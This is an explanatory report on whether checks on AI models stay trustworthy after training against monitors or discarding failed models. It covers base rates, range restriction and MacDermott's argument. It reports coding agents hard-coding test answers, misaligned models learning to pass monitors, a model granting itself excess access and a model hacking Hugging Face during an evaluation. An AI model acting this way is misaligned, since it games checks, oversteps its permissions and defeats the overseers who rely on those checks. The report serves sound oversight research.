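# When training against an oversight signal makes later checks more or less trustworthy

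## The goal, the training signal and the held-out check

AI developers judge their models by scores. A score can come from a suite of software tests, a second language model that inspects the first one's work (a monitor), a small classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations (a probe), or a person who reviews a sample of outputs. Developers use some of these scores in training, where an algorithm adjusts the model to improve them. They keep others out of training to check the result.

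The two uses interact because training a model to lower a monitor's suspicion score changes the model. A probe that separated good work from bad before training may do so better, worse or equally well afterwards. Whether developers can still trust the probe depends partly on statistics and partly on what causes the scores. People can also easily misunderstand one another on this question, because "the check is still valid" can mean several things that don't necessarily change together.

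### A coding agent and its overseers

Take a coding agent, a language model that receives a programming problem, writes and runs code, and submits a solution. Its developers' goal, G, is code that solves the problem in general, with no answers hard-coded to fit the tests. Nobody can measure G directly on millions of solutions, so the developers use a base objective, B, which rewards the agent for the number of tests its code passes.

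B and G can differ because code can pass a test without solving the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, catalogues the ways this happens. One of them, "visible-test overfitting", is code specialised to the particular test cases the agent can see. To discourage it, the developers add a monitor that gives every solution a suspicion score. This score is the oversight signal, S, and the training procedure subtracts it from the reward. After training, the developers examine the agent with a held-out check, H, which is a probe or a human audit whose verdict never entered the reward.

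Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, used almost exactly this arrangement to train a small open model. One visible test determined the reward, a monitor's score reduced it, and hidden tests labelled the outcomes. Across six training runs against two related monitors, the median suspicion score always ended at zero, but the share of solutions that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9% to 94%. A developer who saw only S could not have told the best of these runs from the worst, which is the reason to keep an H.

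The held-out check (H) also differs from the goal (G). Hidden tests, for example, are a decent check on hard-coding, but they wrongly pass some solutions and wrongly fail others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and withheld up to ten of each problem's test cases. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, one agent produced three rule-of-thumb solutions that passed every visible and hidden test without solving the problem in general. Across the three agents, four legitimate attempts failed a hidden test.

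Being held out is also a matter of degree. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers) argues that the overlap between the failures of the evaluation scores and those of the training scores is what matters. If S and H are two language models with similar prompts about cheating, H is outside the reward only in a weak sense. A probe or a human auditor is presumably more independent of S, but how much more would have to be measured.

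*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "base objective" for whatever criterion a training process uses to choose between possible systems. In that usage, the base objective would be the whole reward, tests passed minus the monitor's penalty. Here "base objective" means only B, the reward before oversight was added, because this report studies the effect of adding S.

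Developers care about the relation of H to G, which is whether a clean audit means correct, honest code. The relation of H to B also matters because training is designed to raise B, so anything correlated with B will move too, even before S is added. This relation can be positive or negative. High B goes with a clean audit if solutions pass more tests because the agent is more skilled, but with a bad audit if they pass more because of hard-coded answers. H's relation to B can therefore reverse while its relation to G stays strong.

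### Outputs of one model, models from one method

A correlation always belongs to some population, and there are two natural ones here.

A probe can be tested across the outputs of a single model or across the models that a training method could produce. In the first case, one can collect ten thousand solutions by the same agent and check whether the ones the probe flags are the hard-coded ones. In the second, one can repeat the training with different random seeds or slightly different settings and check whether the agents with worse average probe scores hard-code more often. These agents can differ greatly. In one of Zhou and Tao's configurations, three runs that differed only in their random seed ended with 16%, 88% and 94% of solutions passing the visible test but failing a hidden one.

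A check can do well in one population and badly in the other. If the probe makes large random errors on single solutions, its scores correlate only weakly with G over one agent's outputs, but its average over thousands of solutions may still rank agents accurately because the errors cancel. Suppose instead that the probe picks out hard-coded solutions well within each agent's work, but its average score also varies between agents for irrelevant reasons, such as coding style. Then it is useful for sorting one agent's solutions but nearly useless for choosing between agents.

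Research on language models as judges shows the gap in practice. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five such judges with human votes on 4,000 head-to-head contests among nine systems. Agreement on single verdicts was poor, with a median kappa of 0.217, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On the ranking of the nine systems, the median Kendall's tau was 0.667, where 0 means unrelated orders and 1 means identical ones. Kappa and tau are not directly comparable, but a tau of 0.667 means that the judge put 30 of the 36 possible pairs of systems in the same order as the human voters did, which is much better than the single verdicts would suggest. The worst judge, with a tau of 0.167, matched the human order on 21 pairs. With only nine systems, a few reversed pairs change tau a lot.

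Search engine researchers check language-model judges in the same two ways, on individual relevance labels and on the ranking of systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) leaves open whether judges that rank a wide range of systems correctly can also distinguish between a few strong ones that differ only slightly in quality. The same concern applies to AI oversight, where the models that reach a final audit have usually done well on everything else.

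Whether to release the coding agent depends on the population of models, and whether to accept a given piece of its code depends on the population of outputs. An experiment that measures one population gives only indirect evidence about the other.

### Measuring validity, and measuring how hard one has optimised

Validity here means how much we can learn about the goal from a check in a given population. There are three common ways to measure it.

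Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Anything that narrows or widens the spread of either quantity can therefore change the correlation, including selection on a third score.

Separation is how far apart a check puts the good and bad cases. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Li (2024) explains in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* that this is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. For a monitor, that is the chance that a bad solution gets a higher suspicion score than a good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Before training, Zhou and Tao's usable monitors scored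 between 0.73 and 0.78, so they ranked roughly three in four pairs correctly.

D-prime is the gap between the average score of bad cases and the average score of good ones, measured in standard deviations. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d-prime of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a d-prime of 2 to 0.92. D-prime is easier to work with for strong checks, whose AUROCs are all close to 1.

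The remaining measure is the chance that a passing case is good. Medical statisticians call the equivalent figure for a diagnostic test its predictive value. Developers often want to know this figure because they must decide what to do with a model that has passed.

Two further terms describe how strongly outputs have been optimized for a score, which is separate from how valid the score is. Best-of-n sampling means drawing n outputs from a model and keeping the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the new model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. It is zero if the distribution hasn't changed.

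Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use both to track optimisation against a learned reward. For best-of-n, they calculate the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 0.64 for the best of four outputs, 5.9 for the best of a thousand and 10 for the best of sixty thousand, so drawing more samples changes a model's effective behaviour rather slowly. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n.

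The general principle here is Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is a sound warning but a vague prediction, because it leaves open in what sense the measure stops being good, over which population, and whether measures that nobody made a target also get worse.

### One check, several base rates

The measures of validity can diverge even when the check doesn't change. Suppose a check passes 90% of good solutions and fails 90% of bad ones, and we apply it to 10,000 solutions.

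If half of the solutions are good, the check passes 4,500 good ones and 500 bad ones. So 90% of passing solutions are good, and the correlation between passing and being good is 0.80. If 99% of the solutions are good, the check passes 8,910 of the 9,900 good ones and 10 of the 100 bad ones. Then 99.9% of passing solutions are good, but the correlation drops to about 0.26.

| Base rate of good cases | Correlation of passing with goodness | AUROC | Passing cases that are good | Failing cases that are bad |
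|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.90 | 98.8% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.26 | 0.90 | 99.9% | 8.3% |

The predictive value follows from Bayes' rule. Good cases pass nine times as often as bad ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a case is good by 9, the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 99 to 1 become 891 to 1.

The correlation comes from a formula that Li gives in an equivalent form:

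r = (a − b) × √[ p(1 − p) / q(1 − q) ]

Here p is the base rate, a is the share of good cases that pass, b is the share of bad cases that pass, and q is the share of all cases that pass. The first factor, 0.8 in this example, is a property of the check. The second depends on the mix of cases. When nearly all cases are good, there is little variation in goodness to detect, but the check still fails the same share of good cases. At the 99% base rate, 990 of the 1,080 solutions it fails are good.

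The same thing happens with continuous scores. Metsämuuronen (2026), in *General formulae for transforming Pearson’s r to the scale of Cohen’s d*, shows that a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a separation of 0.52 standard deviations when the two groups are equal in size, and 1.18 when they split 95 to 5. Correlations from populations with different base rates can therefore differ even when the separation is the same.

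This can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Mind your prevalence!*, by Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), who work on predicting the properties of chemicals, constructs a case in which a classifier has higher rates of both kinds of error on one dataset than on another, but also a higher correlation, only because the share of positives differs.

Coding agents can show shifts in base rate as large as those in the table. In Gabor and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on one of the 145 clear problems and on four of the nine whose tests rejected some valid answers. If the base rate is the share of problems without hard-coding, Codex's was 99% on the clear problems and 56% on the other nine. Nine problems is a small sample, but the other two agents showed the same jump in hard-coding.

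All of this assumed that the check's error rates stay the same, and they may not. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a paper on medical tests, states that error rates carry over between populations only if nothing but the true status of a case affects the result. The coding experiments show how that condition can fail. Measured against human review, a GPT-5 judge made one mistake on 290 solutions to clear problems and four on 18 solutions to ambiguous ones, although Gabor and colleagues consider nearly all of those four defensible. Training can also break the condition, because it can change what good and bad solutions look like as well as how many there are of each.

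A fall in correlation after training is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the base rate starts at 50% and the correlation at 0.80. If training on S removes nearly all the hard-coding and doesn't change the probe's error rates, the correlation falls to 0.26 and 99.9% of passing solutions are good. If training instead doesn't change the amount of hard-coding but raises the share of bad solutions that pass the probe from 10% to 70%, the correlation falls to 0.25 and only 56% of passing solutions are good. An auditor who tracked only the correlation would see almost the same decline in both cases. The question is which of these quantities (the base rate, the separation, the correlation, the chance that a passing case is good) training on a signal changes, in which direction, and why.

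## Discarding models that fail a test, compared with training them to pass it

A developer who has a test for bad behaviour can include it in the reward, so that training pushes the model towards passing, or keep it out of the reward and discard the finished model if it fails. The test is an oversight signal (S) in the first case and a held-out check (H) in the second. Discarding differs from training in more than speed and strength, even though both end with a model that passes.

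Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that this is a mistake, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* later drew on his argument. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, accepts the arithmetic but disputes what follows from it. Both sides consider the population of models a developer might train. They call a model aligned if it has the aims its developers intended, so alignment is the goal (G) here.

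### One training idea in ten

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model. An idea picked at random yields an aligned model 10% of the time. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to get round, because for any misaligned model that fails it, there is another misaligned model with almost the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that passes. The same is true of aligned models.

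Suppose the developer keeps the test out of training. In 100 runs, about 10 models will be aligned, and 9 of those will pass. About 90 will be misaligned, and 9 of those will also pass. Half of the 18 passing models are therefore aligned, so a developer who tries ideas at random until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned model.

The number of failures along the way doesn't matter. Each run fails with probability 0.82 and produces an aligned model that passes with probability 0.09, so the chance that the search ends with an aligned model is

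0.09 × (1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + …) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5

Only 18% of runs pass, so the search takes 1/0.18, or about 5.6, runs on average.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test. A small change to the weights can make a misaligned model that would have failed pass instead, while leaving it misaligned. If training always makes that kind of change, every model passes, a pass carries no information, and the chance of alignment stays at 10%. MacDermott is less sure of the 10% than of the 50%, because the 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, while the 10% rests on a guess about how gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, would respond to the penalty.

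In MacDermott's illustration, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and both test people by asking them to translate one short sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street, and the first one who passes very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize, so anybody who reads it can get the translation from ChatGPT before meeting him. His winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

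The analogy works because the test is so short. If Bob had announced an hour-long conversation a year in advance, some people would have learned French for the money. Whether training on a test produces the real ability or an imitation depends on which is easier to learn, and MacDermott assumes in this example that the imitation is easier.

MacDermott considers discarding an exception to Goodhart's law, which seems right for this procedure because the pass mark is fixed. A model that passes on the fiftieth attempt has been selected no more strongly than one that passes on the first. If a developer instead trained fifty models and kept the highest scorer, selection would get stronger with every model added. A developer who used the scores to choose which idea to try next would be tuning on the test, as MacDermott concedes people usually do with validation scores.

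MacDermott also considers a much worse case, in which the base rate of alignment is 1% and aligned models pass the test only twice as often as misaligned ones. Passing then raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. Combining several tests would help if their errors were independent. Seven tests of this quality would multiply the odds by 128 and raise the probability of alignment to 56%. But if aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 45%, fewer than one run in a hundred produces a model that passes all seven, and finding one takes about 118 runs on average.

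### Training can raise the base rate

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* starts from Bayes' rule, with the training method written in explicitly. For any method,

odds of alignment after a pass = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds of alignment before the test

The bracket is the test's likelihood ratio and the last term is the base rate, expressed as odds. The choice of training method affects both. To compare two methods, one divides one equation by the other:

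(likelihood ratio 1 / likelihood ratio 2) × (base-rate odds 1 / base-rate odds 2)

If the product is above 1, the first method gives better models after testing. An argument that training ruins the test concerns only the first factor. For example, a fall in the likelihood ratio from 10 to 1 does no net harm if the base-rate odds rise tenfold.

In MacDermott's example, discarding models that fail the test gives odds of 1 to 1. A method that trains on the test does better if its base-rate odds times its likelihood ratio exceed 1, which requires a base rate above 1/(1 + likelihood ratio).

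| Likelihood ratio left after training on the test | Base rate needed to match discarding |
|---|---|
| 9 | 10% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |

If training makes the test useless, it has to raise the base rate from 10% to more than 50% to do better than discarding, which is a large increase. A much smaller increase is enough if the test remains partly informative. Suppose training on the test triples the base rate to 30% and cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 4. The odds that a passing model is aligned are then 3/7 × 4, or 12 to 7, so 63% of passing models are aligned. If all aligned models and a quarter of misaligned ones pass, finding a passing model also takes fewer runs, about 2.1 on average instead of 5.6.

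The reply uses a thought experiment to explain why training on a test could raise the base rate of aligned models. The test is about the weakest imaginable: asking the model whether it is aligned. The developer trains a model to a low level of ability, asks the question, and starts again until the model says yes. Training then continues on a curriculum that honest models find easier to learn from than dishonest ones, with a penalty whenever the model answers no. The finished model will almost certainly say yes, so its answer is no longer evidence that it is aligned. But if the early screening and the curriculum worked, more of the finished models will be aligned than would otherwise have been.

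Nearly all the benefit in this example comes from the curriculum, and nobody has shown that such a curriculum exists. The example still shows that a test can become uninformative because training succeeded. If every model a developer produces has the property the test is meant to detect, the test no longer distinguishes between them, but the developer has lost nothing important.

Training on a test can also lower the base rate. The reply's example is a test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with small flaws would admit to them and fail, while a misaligned one could pass by admitting nothing. The likelihood ratio is then below 1, so the developer would do better to keep the first model it trains, whatever its result, than to keep training models until one passes.

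The reply also questions whether a developer can strictly keep a test out of training. The ordinary training objective already includes much that correlates with alignment, and internet text may include examples of the tests the developer has in mind. The base objective (B) may therefore improve models' scores on the test even before a developer adds a penalty. The reply suggests sometimes removing from training whatever would help a model get round the test. More models would then fail, and passing might be stronger evidence of alignment.

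### Early tests, late tests and nearby models

Some tests are hard to fake early in training and easy to fake later. A weak model may be unable to work out what a test is for, while a strong one can. A model's aims may also be easier to change early on. The reply suggests that values become "sticky", so pressure that would have shaped a model's aims early in training only teaches it to appear to have the right aims if applied later. It compares this to tests of cultural belonging that work on children and fail on adults.

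If that is correct, it counts against both of MacDermott's options when the developer applies them at the end of training. Suppose 80% of misaligned models can pass the test by the end of training, even though no one trained them to. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.8, so discarding the models that fail raises the chance of alignment only from 10% to 11%, even though the test was kept out of training.

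The reply's remedy is to discard models earlier, while they are still weak, which also takes far less compute. If the developer can run the test a tenth of the way through training, MacDermott's search takes the equivalent of about 1.5 full runs instead of 5.6, because each failure wastes only a tenth of a run. But a model aligned at that stage has to stay aligned through the other nine-tenths. The more malleable its early values are, the less an early pass guarantees about the finished model. Early discarding therefore relies on values being hard to change, the same property that makes late training on the test dangerous.

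MacDermott's position is strongest for a test that gradient descent can defeat but a finished model can't defeat by itself. A probe might be such a test, since a model could have little control over its own activations, while gradient descent adjusts everything that produces them. Training on such a probe could make it useless, and holding it out of training would keep it reliable. According to the reply, tests like this could exist but are unlikely for very capable models. Much of the disagreement about probes is over how likely such tests are, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

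The other dispute is over closeness in weight space. MacDermott's 10% relies on there being a passing misaligned model right next to each failing one. The reply points out that proximity alone doesn't determine where training goes, because the rest of the loss (the quantity that training minimises) also has a say. Suppose the penalty for failing is worth 1 unit of loss:

- If the original loss already favours the failing misaligned model over the passing one by 10 units, the penalty changes little, and the test stays about as informative as it was.
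- If the original loss favours the passing one by 10 units, the penalty again changes little, because most misaligned models were going to pass anyway.
- If the original loss hardly distinguishes between them, the penalty decides, and failing misaligned models become passing ones.

MacDermott's example is most naturally read as the last of these, which is probably also the most common in practice. A developer who adds a penalty and finds that models still fail will tend to increase it, and a penalty of 20 units outweighs a preference of 10. Even then, the outcome depends on whether an aligned model is also nearby, and on how the penalty affected early training, when the model was in a different region of weight space. A developer who restarts training with the penalty in place may therefore get a different result from one who adds it at the end.

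### The cost of discarded runs

The number of runs needed can vary widely around the average of 5.6. In MacDermott's example, there is a 37% chance that the first five models all fail. The reply supposes, for illustration, that a run costs $10 billion, so the average search would cost $56 billion. Few organisations would pay that for a model with only an even chance of being aligned, so the main question is what a developer does when it runs out of money or patience.

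Suppose the developer is limited to a few runs and will release the last model even if it fails. The chance of releasing an aligned model is 10% with one run, since the test makes no difference, 23% with three, 32% with five, and 43% with ten. A method that trains on the test and makes it useless, but raises the base rate to 30%, does much worse than an unlimited search. It still beats discarding for any developer who would release a failing model after four runs or fewer. The reply makes the same point in general terms, arguing that with a budget of one run, the outcome depends on the chance that the first model is aligned and hardly at all on the test's validity.

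The comparison changes for a developer who is prepared to release nothing. With five runs and the test held out, the developer has a 31% chance of releasing an aligned model, a 31% chance of releasing a misaligned one, and a 37% chance of releasing none. Training on the test gives a 30% chance of an aligned release and a 70% chance of a misaligned one. Holding the test out therefore cuts the chance of a misaligned release by more than half, while the chance of an aligned release stays almost the same. The budget argument for training on a test is strongest for developers who will release something regardless.

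MacDermott wrote the original argument against the view that a company that detects misalignment has only two options, pausing, which is implausible, or training against the detector, which is hopeless. Companies do sometimes pause, at least briefly. In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after one of its models hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. A delay of weeks costs much less than discarding a finished model, so this is only weak evidence that a company would discard five in a row.

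### Ideas that fail together

So far, each attempt has had an independent 10% chance of success. The reply rejects this assumption in a footnote. Runs at one company may differ in only a few settings. Even ideas that look very different come from the same research community, with shared data, habits and misconceptions. If alignment is much harder than that community believes, most of the ideas on the list will fail for the same reason.

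In the extreme case, every idea works in 10% of possible worlds and none works in the other 90%. A single run still has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, and if a developer's first model passes the test, there is still a 50% chance that it is aligned. But a developer who keeps training new models until one passes will eventually get a pass in every world, including those where no model is aligned, so the model that passes has only a 10% chance of being aligned overall. Discarding failed models then does no better than training on a useless test, and it takes 9.1 runs on average.

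Each failure divides the odds of being in a good world by nine, so a first failure lowers the probability from 10% to 1.2%. A pass on the second run only brings it back up to 10%.

Suppose, as an intermediate case, that in half of all worlds 20% of ideas work and in the other half none do. The base rate is again 10%.

| Failures before the first pass | Independent ideas | Some worlds hopeless (half) | All ideas work or none do |
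|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% | under 0.01% |
| Average over all searches | 50% | 35% | 10% |

So MacDermott's policy needs a stopping rule. If the ideas are strongly correlated, a pass is good evidence on the first try but poor evidence after several failures, and a developer who has seen several failures should doubt the whole list. Failures can also raise confidence in the remaining ideas. If the developer knew that exactly one of ten ideas works, rejecting one would raise the chance for each of the rest from 10% to about 11%.

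Rerunning the same training recipe with a new random seed may not count as an independent attempt. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated this fine-tuning on a range of open models with two seeds each. Of 11 models, two showed a significant effect with both seeds, six with neither, and three with only one. The sizes of the effects correlated across seeds at about 0.92, or 0.80 without the model that had the largest effect, so a new seed mostly gave a similar result. But the three runs by Zhou and Tao that differed only in their seed ended far apart, so how similar reruns are varies a great deal with the kind of training.

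There is less evidence on ideas that really do differ. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Anthropic had its model Claude devise and try training methods against ten alignment failures. Claude found a fix for all ten, and the best methods also worked on tests withheld from the search. So for those failures, at least, some methods do work. However, researchers could already measure these failures well, and the worry about correlated ideas is greatest for failures they can't measure well.

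MacDermott shows that discarding doesn't change a test's error rates if attempts are independent and the pass mark is fixed, whereas training can change them. This refutes the claim that the two apply the same kind of pressure at different strengths. The 10% figure for training is still an assumption, which later experiments on training against detectors can check. The reply shows that the comparison should include the base rate and that neither policy is better in every case. It doesn't show that training on any actual test raises the base rate enough to outweigh the damage to the test, and its objection about correlated ideas weakens the case for discarding without strengthening the case for training.

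### What developers discard in practice

AI companies do use tests to decide whether a model can be used. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that the model had to go through before employees could use it internally. But MacDermott's procedure also replaces a blocked model with a fresh attempt, whereas companies usually do something between making a fresh attempt and training the same model further.

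Anthropic stated in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that it doesn't train directly against its training monitors, alignment audits or deployment monitors. When one of these reveals a subtle problem, staff look for the cause, build a simple evaluation that recreates the problem, and test fixes against it. The training data for the fix comes from a source separate from both the original check and the new evaluation. For example, during early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have. Anthropic added training environments that penalised this and deliberately made them unlike its evaluations. It left out any reward for completing the task because such a reward could have encouraged more covert versions of the behaviour.

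This is closer to moving to a better idea on the list than to either of MacDermott's options. Developers learn something from the failure about what went wrong, so the next model should be more likely to be aligned. The reply similarly recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to find out which training ideas are bad, rather than resampling blindly. That preference is hard to dispute when the ideas are correlated. Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that many rounds of fixing risk indirectly tuning the model to the audits.

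*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that the chance that the next attempt avoids the fault depends on how far back the developer rolls the run and how much the evaluations revealed about the fault. If the fault arose in the first half of training and the developer redoes only the last tenth of the run, the new model inherits it. This is another instance of the all-or-none case, so a pass after such a restart deserves little trust.

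Anthropic has restarted training at least once for reasons of this kind. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's August 2026 account of a faulty dataset. The dataset was supposed to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour, but a bug caused it to teach the bad behaviour as well. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but the company still retrained from a point before the dataset was used, and the result became Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Because Anthropic knew where the fault had entered, it could discard only part of the run and still get something close to a fresh draw with respect to that fault.

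Developers can also discard single episodes, or attempts at a task, and let the training run continue. Unlike discarding whole models, this can train the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Suppose the model cheats in 10% of episodes and a monitor catches 90% of the cheating. Dropping the flagged episodes cuts the share of cheating in the training data from 10% to about 1%. But the remaining cheating is all the kind the monitor misses, and if it earns a high reward, training reinforces it. thezvi quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raising this worry with OpenAI in August 2026. The company had announced that its new monitors would alert staff to likely breaches of critical security boundaries, and that staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Micah Carroll replied for OpenAI that the company was trying to be careful about it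 and still had many details to settle.

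## How selecting on one score changes the correlation between two others

MacDermott's developer discards models with a test and then relies on the same test as grounds for trusting the one that is left. A developer can also select with one score (S) and examine the remaining models with another (H). Discarding models doesn't alter the ones that remain, but it can change the correlation between H and the goal (G), because a correlation depends on which models are in the population. The correlation can rise or fall, depending on how S relates to H and G.

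Personnel psychologists worked out most of the statistics long ago because employers have the same problem. Employers want to know whether a test predicts performance among all applicants, but they only see the performance of the people they hire.

### Tests that look weak among the people they admitted

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps admitted 1,036 applicants to pilot training regardless of their scores on five aptitude tests. The psychologist Robert Thorndike described the results in his 1949 textbook, *Personnel Selection*. Among all 1,036, a composite of the tests correlated 0.64 with success in training. Among the 136 who would have met the strict standards then in force, it correlated only 0.18. The correlation for one test, of physical coordination, fell from 0.40 to −0.03. If the Air Corps had admitted only those 136, the composite would have looked poor and the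 coordination test worthless.

This effect is called range restriction. The people selected have similar scores, and small differences in score can't predict much. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people who passed.

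The statistician Karl Pearson published formulas for the effect in 1903, in a paper on how natural selection changes the correlations between organs. Thorndike later adapted them for personnel testing. The simplest covers direct restriction, in which the employer selects on the test under study. Let r be the correlation between S and G before selection, and let u be the standard deviation of S after selection divided by its standard deviation before. As Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, set out, the correlation after selection is

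r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If both variables are measured in standard deviations, G can be written as rS plus a remainder that is unrelated to S and has variance 1 − r². Selection shrinks the variance of S from 1 to u² but leaves the remainder unchanged. The variance of G therefore becomes r²u² + 1 − r², and its covariance with S becomes ru². Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the formula.

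Suppose S is a monitor's score for a coding agent's solutions, reversed so that a higher score means less suspicion, and that S correlates 0.7 with the solutions' true quality. The values of u below come from *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (Le and Schmidt, 2006), which uses them for scores that follow a bell curve.

| Share of solutions kept | u | Correlation of S with G among those kept | Rise in average G, in standard deviations |
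|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.23 |

The correlation nearly halves under the strictest selection, while the average solution improves by more than a standard deviation. The monitor's score predicts a solution's quality with a typical error of 0.71 standard deviations both before and after selection. The correlation falls because the selected solutions vary less in quality.

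Best-of-n sampling has a milder effect than keeping the top 10% of one large pool. A developer who keeps the best of ten solutions to each problem keeps one even when all ten are poor. This leaves u at about 0.59 and the correlation at 0.50, compared with 0.41 and 0.37 for the single pool.

The formula is only moderately accurate for Thorndike's pilots. The 136 were the top 13%. If they were selected on the composite, the correlation should have dropped from 0.64 to about 0.34, but it dropped to 0.18. With so few people, chance could explain part of the gap, but the formula's assumptions may also have failed.

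### When a third score does the selecting

Direct restriction describes what happens to S. A held-out check (H) has a different relation to the selection, because nobody used it to choose the survivors. Psychologists call this indirect restriction, and according to Le and Schmidt it is almost always the kind that occurs in real data. The formula needs three correlations from before selection:

- r, between G and H, which is the validity of the check
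- a, between G and S
- b, between H and S

It also needs k = 1 − u², the share of S's variance that selection removes. The new correlation between G and H is

r′ = (r − abk) / √[(1 − a²k)(1 − b²k)]

*A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007) gives an equivalent formula. S accounts for a share a² of the variance of G, a share b² of the variance of H, and an amount ab of their covariance. Selection removes the fraction k of each of these three amounts. If H and S are the same score, then b is 1, r equals a, and the formula reduces to the direct formula.

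The formula assumes that the averages of G and H change linearly with S, and that their scatter around those lines is the same at every value of S. It also assumes that selection depends only on S and leaves each member unchanged. The last assumption doesn't hold for training, which changes the members.

Keeping the top 10% on S removes 83% of its variance, so k is 0.83. The effect on the check then depends heavily on a and b.

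| What S and H have in common | a | b | Validity of H before | Validity of H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the goal (independent errors) | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The goal and some errors | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Nothing (S and H measure different parts of the goal) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Only a nuisance unrelated to the goal | 0 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With independent errors, S and H correlate only because both track G, so b is a times r, or 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Selection narrows the spread of quality among the solutions but doesn't otherwise affect the check. A one-unit increase in G still raises H by 0.6 on average, with the same scatter. This is the continuous version of the earlier drop in correlation caused by a change in the base rate alone. A developer who saw H's correlation with G drop from 0.60 to 0.50 in this way would have no reason to replace H.

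Selection has a different effect when S and H share errors. Suppose both are language models that give too much credit to confident comments in the code. Many of the solutions that survive selection on S were overrated for their comments, and H overrates the same ones. Among the survivors, a one-unit improvement in G raises H's score by only 0.33 instead of 0.6. H is therefore worse at telling good solutions from bad ones in this group, even though neither H nor any solution has changed.

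These two situations would be hard to distinguish from the correlation alone, but an auditor with some reliable labels for G could compare the slope of H on G before and after selection. If the slope is unchanged, the drop in correlation comes from the narrower range, but if it has fallen, the check shares errors with the score used for selection.

Selecting on S can also raise H's validity. Suppose the developers want code that is both correct and easy to maintain, and the two qualities are unrelated. S measures only maintainability, and H measures only correctness. The survivors are all fairly maintainable, so most of the remaining differences in overall quality are differences in correctness, which H measures. H therefore correlates more strongly with overall quality, although it measures correctness only as well as it did before.

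If S captures only a nuisance, selecting on it makes H a more valid measure of quality. For example, human auditors might prefer short solutions even when length is unrelated to quality. Selecting on length leaves solutions of similar length, so the auditors' preference affects their scores less, and the scores follow quality more closely. But average quality doesn't improve, because S carried no information about it.

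As selection on S gets stricter, k approaches 1 and the formula approaches the partial correlation, which is the correlation between G and H among cases with identical scores on S. For the four rows of the table, the partial correlations are 0.47, 0.22, 0.63 and 0.63. So a check with independent errors keeps most of its validity even under very strict selection, provided that the straight-line assumptions hold in the extreme tail, and they may well not hold there.

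### Berkson's paradox

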